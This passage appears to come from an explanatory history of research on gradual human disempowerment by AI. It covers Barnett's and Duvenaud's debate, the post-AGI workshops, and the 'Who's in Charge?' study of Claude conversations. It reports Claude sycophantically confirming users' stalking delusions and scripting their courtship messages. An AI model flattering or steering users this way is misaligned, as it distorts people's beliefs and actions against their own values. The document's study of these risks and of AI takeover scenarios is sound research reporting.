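Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the automation company Mechanize later in 2025, questioned whether gradual disempowerment would be a catastrophe. In a comment to Kulveit and colleagues on 30 January, Barnett compared humanity to the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost power relative to everyone else, but as individuals they were not necessarily worse off, and most other people gained. Barnett also argued that AIs might be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and that people could then let them grow in power peacefully, as parents let children become independent.

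Another commenter asked what people could offer in trade once machines did everything better. Barnett replied that people would still have property and could live on it, as retired people do, and that the law would protect them, as it now protects each person from the much greater combined strength of everyone else. The commenter was not convinced that humans could bind superintelligent AI with laws, any more than chimpanzees could have passed a law to keep humans out of their forests.

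The commenter also asked what would happen if AIs were better investors. Suppose humans own 99% of all capital and earn 5% a year on it, while AIs earn 10% on the other 1%. If everyone reinvests everything, the AIs will own half of all capital in about a hundred years. Humans would be far richer than when they started, so their disempowerment would be only relative, and Barnett could accept this outcome. But they would need the law to keep protecting their property as the AIs became more powerful than they were.

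In his interview with Wiblin, released in January 2026, Duvenaud drew the opposite lesson from the aristocracy, that existing advantages may not secure a place in a new economy. The English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see industry coming, but they still missed out on most of the new wealth. The comparison probably understates the risk to humanity, because aristocrats who lost their position could still take jobs or marry into industrial families.

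Duvenaud also expects arguments like Barnett's to contribute to disempowerment. He told Wiblin that the resources needed to keep one "legacy human" might support millions of virtual beings that seemed more sympathetic and morally better, so keeping the human could come to look irresponsible. The show notes for his December 2025 Future of Life Institute interview, *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, similarly list the erosion of property rights and the possibility that aligning AI with humanity will become unpopular. This prediction doesn't answer Barnett, because his argument could contribute to disempowerment and still be correct.

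Davidson partly agreed with Barnett. He thought it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AIs that were more competent and better motivated than people. Matthew Adelstein went further in a later interview with Forethought. He called such a handoff the most likely route to a great future and said that permanently adopting current human values would be a catastrophe. Better economic forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because it is mainly about whether human control matters in itself or only because it tends to produce good outcomes.

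### Douglas on democratic control

Forethought also interviewed Douglas, in an episode titled *Is Gradual Disempowerment Inevitable?*, released on 9 September 2025. In online comments since then, Douglas has suggested, among other remedies, giving people good reasons to trust AIs in limited roles, for example as neutral arbitrators, which could make agreements between rivals much easier to reach. This would reduce the cost that Duvenaud had asked about, and, like Greenblatt's objection, it relies partly on trustworthy AI.

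However, Douglas does not want to leave those agreements to a small group of leaders. Some people who worry about AI would accept a brief period of near-dictatorship as part of a plan to get through the transition safely. Douglas would prefer near-dictatorship to "doom", but would accept a somewhat higher risk of doom to avoid near-dictatorship. To Douglas, making the public reasonable enough to govern AI seems hard, but perhaps easier than making AI so aligned that the public isn't needed.

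## Workshops, studies and students since July 2025

On 29 May 2025, while critics were still arguing about the paper, Douglas posted *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* to find people to continue the work. The post is a long list of open questions, which Douglas had discussed with Duvenaud, Krueger and Kulveit. Douglas offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans sent in, and received at least seven. Douglas thought a smart undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the questions in 10 to 20 hours, which suggests that people had done little work on them.

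Several projects start from the objections of early 2025. Douglas wanted someone to build the best version of each objection, including the strategy-stealing assumption, and work out what else must be true for it to succeed. Douglas expected that property rights would not hold by default, though many models assume they will, and asked when they had failed in the past and what makes them stable now. Other projects are historical, such as studies of how the British aristocracy lost its position with so little bloodshed, or why Norway did not become a rentier state. Douglas also suggested running simulations with hundreds of AI agents to see which ideas spread from one AI to another. The paper's argument about culture badly lacked a way to observe the process on a small scale, which these simulations would provide.

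Another proposal was to build AI that makes people better at their work instead of replacing them, with benchmarks that score a person and an AI as a team. One commenter objected that this would at best delay full automation a little. Douglas agreed that this was probably true, but thought it was worth extending the period in which a person with an AI can outperform the AI alone, because it was an especially good time to get useful things done. From June 2025 to March 2026, Duvenaud advised Workshop Labs, a company with a similar aim. He told Wiblin that it wanted to let people create and own digital "clones" of their expertise.

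Douglas's most wanted project was measuring disempowerment, as the January paper had recommended, but he was making no effort to do it. In August 2025 Duvenaud told Wiblin about a proposed Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people were losing. Douglas had already described some of the difficulties. Some of what matters most is hard to measure, and the governments that would use an index may themselves gain from reducing people's influence. An indicator also becomes less reliable once someone has a reason to improve the number. For example, if the index counted official decisions signed by a human, an agency could have people keep signing while software made the decisions.

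### Three workshops on life after AGI

The collaborators put their questions to people in other fields at a workshop in Vancouver on 14 July 2025, alongside ICML. According to Schaeffer's *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025), Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit organised it. In *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they asked what roles people could play once AI surpassed them, and which good equilibria, if any, would be stable. An equilibrium is a state of affairs that lasts because nobody involved gains by changing course alone.

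Joe Carlsmith of the funder Open Philanthropy gave a keynote on whether good agents can compete with "locusts", beings that want only to turn all available resources into more of themselves. Good values can be a disadvantage, since an agent that refuses to lie, for instance, can't use any strategy that requires lying. In his notes, Schaeffer recorded two possible answers, that good agents could copy the locusts' strategies or that everyone could agree to limit the competition. Carlsmith thought the copying could fail in many ways and was unsure how likely an agreement was.

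Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto whose work *Gradual Disempowerment* had cited, presented research with Allan Dafoe on how competition shapes states. A state's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition tends to select some institutions over others. A technology that looks harmless can make people worse off by giving an advantage to states that treat them badly. Suppose cameras bought to catch thieves also make it easier to break strikes. A government that uses them this way may outproduce its neighbour, which then has to do the same or fall behind.

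Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, replied to MacInnes. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones multiply, to argue that an equilibrium that preserves citizens' welfare can exist when only two states compete. A world dominated by the United States and China might come close to that condition. The exchange matters for the 2025 paper because it makes the effect of competition depend on conditions that researchers can specify. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which supported the workshop, summarized both talks in *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Schaeffer was less impressed by MacInnes's talk, and couldn't tell whether it was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong".

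Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University had evidence about culture. Qiu studied how AI-generated text influences what people write, which in turn influences AI, and how this loop can entrench a belief or practice. Kulveit had described a similar process without data.

Duvenaud came away thinking that nobody had proposed a plausible path to a post-AGI world that respects human interests. The best plan still seemed to be asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights hold. He told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that he wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. He also worried that a workshop full of experts might "make it seem like experts are calmly handling the situation".

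Stephen Casper and Maria Kostylew joined Duvenaud, Douglas and Kulveit for the next workshop, in San Diego on 3 December 2025. In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) announced it for the first day of NeurIPS. They assumed, much as Greenblatt had in his objection, that AI would transform society and that people would be able to control or align it, and asked what would happen next. The draft programme included the economist Anton Korinek on transformative AI and Beren Millidge on when competition leads to values that people would recognize as their own.

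One of the organisers highlighted Anna Yelizarova's point that a real global basic income would be enormously expensive. Paying each of the world's 8 billion people 10 dollars a day, for example, would cost about 29 trillion dollars a year, roughly a quarter of current world output. A commenter replied that after AGI the world would be so rich that a 1% stake in the AI companies could pay for it. The organiser agreed that growth might eventually make the payments affordable, but worried that people would have to secure them either before an economic upheaval or after losing their leverage.

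The same organiser thought participants still had no good answer to how the world could go well for people, but had begun to agree on useful ways to approach the question. Another participant recalled fairly little technical discussion of economics and politics, mostly because studying these questions is nobody's job. Some attendees thought alignment was easy and wanted to solve the remaining problems, while others thought it was hard and hoped those problems would persuade everyone to stop building AGI.

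Duvenaud's CV lists him as an organiser of both these workshops and of a third, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. The themes in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026) were how politics could adapt once it no longer needs people, what roles AIs might take in society, and where their values would come from. The announced speakers included Paul Christiano, on "A typical, reasonably-good future", and Andrew Critch. Duvenaud had credited these two writers in 2022 for his view of how people might lose control.

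### What people asked Claude

The workshops mostly produced arguments. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, contains measurements, though of something much narrower than the proposed index would cover. It examines how conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude might affect its users. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic led the project, did all the experimental analysis and wrote most of the paper. Miles McCain, also of Anthropic, helped with the technical work. Douglas and Duvenaud supervised the project and helped with the writing.

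The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In one example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade them that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into putting economic needs first, against their own values. Or, short of time, they might submit an AI-written comment that misstates their position. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered in this sense.

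The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. A doctor has the potential to disempower a patient who depends on them for information and treatment, even if the doctor never does so. One Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one then rated the potential for distorted beliefs, values and actions in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a wrong statistic was mild, for example, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot was severe.

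The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would fail it only on severe cases. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

They applied the method to 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common kind, found in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%). Severe potential for distorted values and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

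Conversations on personal subjects were riskier. About 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The 8% includes moderate cases, so comparing it directly with the 0.076% would greatly exaggerate the difference.

In some of the worst conversations, Claude told users in capital letters that their suspicions of organized stalking were confirmed. In others it wrote a user's side of a courtship message by message, including how many hours to wait before replying. Claude rarely fabricated things outright. More often it agreed too readily with what users already believed, the sycophancy that Sharma and Duvenaud had studied in 2024.

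The researchers also looked for signs that users had actually been disempowered. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, users appeared to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, or about 270, they had apparently acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true numbers are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never tell it.

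### Why the rate rose, and what users liked

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Personal subjects became more common over the same period, but this shift doesn't explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects.

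The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also raise the rate by making fewer ordinary mistakes. If 5 of every 100 rated conversations are worrying and 40 are complaints about broken code, removing 30 of the complaints raises the worrying share from 5% to about 7%, although Claude is no more likely to mislead anyone.

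Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They did so even when they had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Conversations in which they had acted against their values got lower ratings than average, because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify these conversations. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how users would have rated a more careful answer.

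Training Claude directly on such ratings might teach it to disempower people. Companies often instead use a preference model, a separate system that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the answers overall, so the model didn't encourage the problem much or correct it.

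### From single conversations to societies

*Who's in Charge?* counts people as fully empowered when they are well informed, know what matters to them and act on it, even if AI has taken their jobs and the government no longer needs their taxes. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario in the 2025 paper could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. Their results, however good or bad, therefore could not have settled whether Kulveit was right.

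They do suggest a connection. Before people have to compete with fully autonomous AIs, they will probably compete with teams of people and AIs. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their human members' values less and less, the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. The data give this idea little support so far, since software development, where people already work heavily with AI, had some of the lowest rates.

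The user ratings are more directly relevant to Greenblatt's argument that loyal advisers would warn people in time. If people prefer an adviser who agrees with them, companies have a reason to supply one, which is roughly what Byrnes feared. But the ratings come from users of a consumer chatbot, and a government or large company might choose its advisers more carefully.

The study also had no comparison group. Friends, horoscopes and online forums also tell people to leave their partners, and Claude may be better or worse than whatever its users would otherwise have consulted. Because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, they couldn't see whether someone became more dependent over months. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) explored a similar question in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, an ethnographic study of 51 daily chatbot users, and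 noted that realistic evidence about cumulative use was still scarce.

### Testing forecasts with old books

Duvenaud also wanted better forecasts of where society was heading. He told Wiblin about the idea of training language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950. Researchers could use such a model to predict later events and compare its predictions with what happened. If the method worked, people might have reason to trust a current model's forecasts of the effects of different policies.

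In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. They tested it on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising each was to the model, in bits per byte of text. A piece of text carries one bit of surprise if the model gave it a probability of one half, and two bits if the probability was one quarter. Surprise increased for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

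This is still far from a test of forecasting, because nobody asked the model to predict anything. A sentence about a satellite may be surprising to the model because of its vocabulary as much as the event. The training data also accidentally included some later text, so the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks will make a model look better at forecasting than it is.

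Transcription errors also make old books hard to use. With the same computing power, a model trained on pages transcribed by conventional scanning software performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software reads more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts, which defeats the purpose of training on old text. Levine and colleagues planned to train a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, by that summer. Even that model would be much weaker than the ones whose forecasts people would want to use today.

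### Krueger, the newspapers and the next researchers

Douglas, Kulveit, Duvenaud and three other researchers also wrote *The Artificial Self* (2026). Krueger did not co-write that paper or *Who's in Charge?*, but he remained in touch with the group. The organisers of the Berkeley workshop announced a talk by him on "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI", a subject that bears on Duvenaud's doubts about whether a delay was feasible.

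Duvenaud also argued in *The Guardian* on 4 May 2025 that AI could make people obsolete as consumers as well as producers, leaving them with little power over their lives. On 18 September, he and another scholar asked in *The Economist* whether democracy could survive the end of human employment.

At least one younger researcher has worked on the subject under the group's guidance, through the MATS training programme rather than a degree at Toronto. GideonF (2025) thanked Duvenaud, Douglas, Krueger and Kulveit as mentors in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, a summary of the project.

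Among Duvenaud's Toronto colleagues, MacInnes has the clearest connection to the paper. MacInnes influenced the authors, who cited MacInnes's work before inviting MacInnes to speak. Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute spoke in Vancouver about aligning institutions together with AI, and in 2025 Lowe, Duvenaud and many others published *Full-Stack Alignment* on the same subject. That paper clearly overlaps with *Gradual Disempowerment*, but Lowe's group may well have reached the idea independently.
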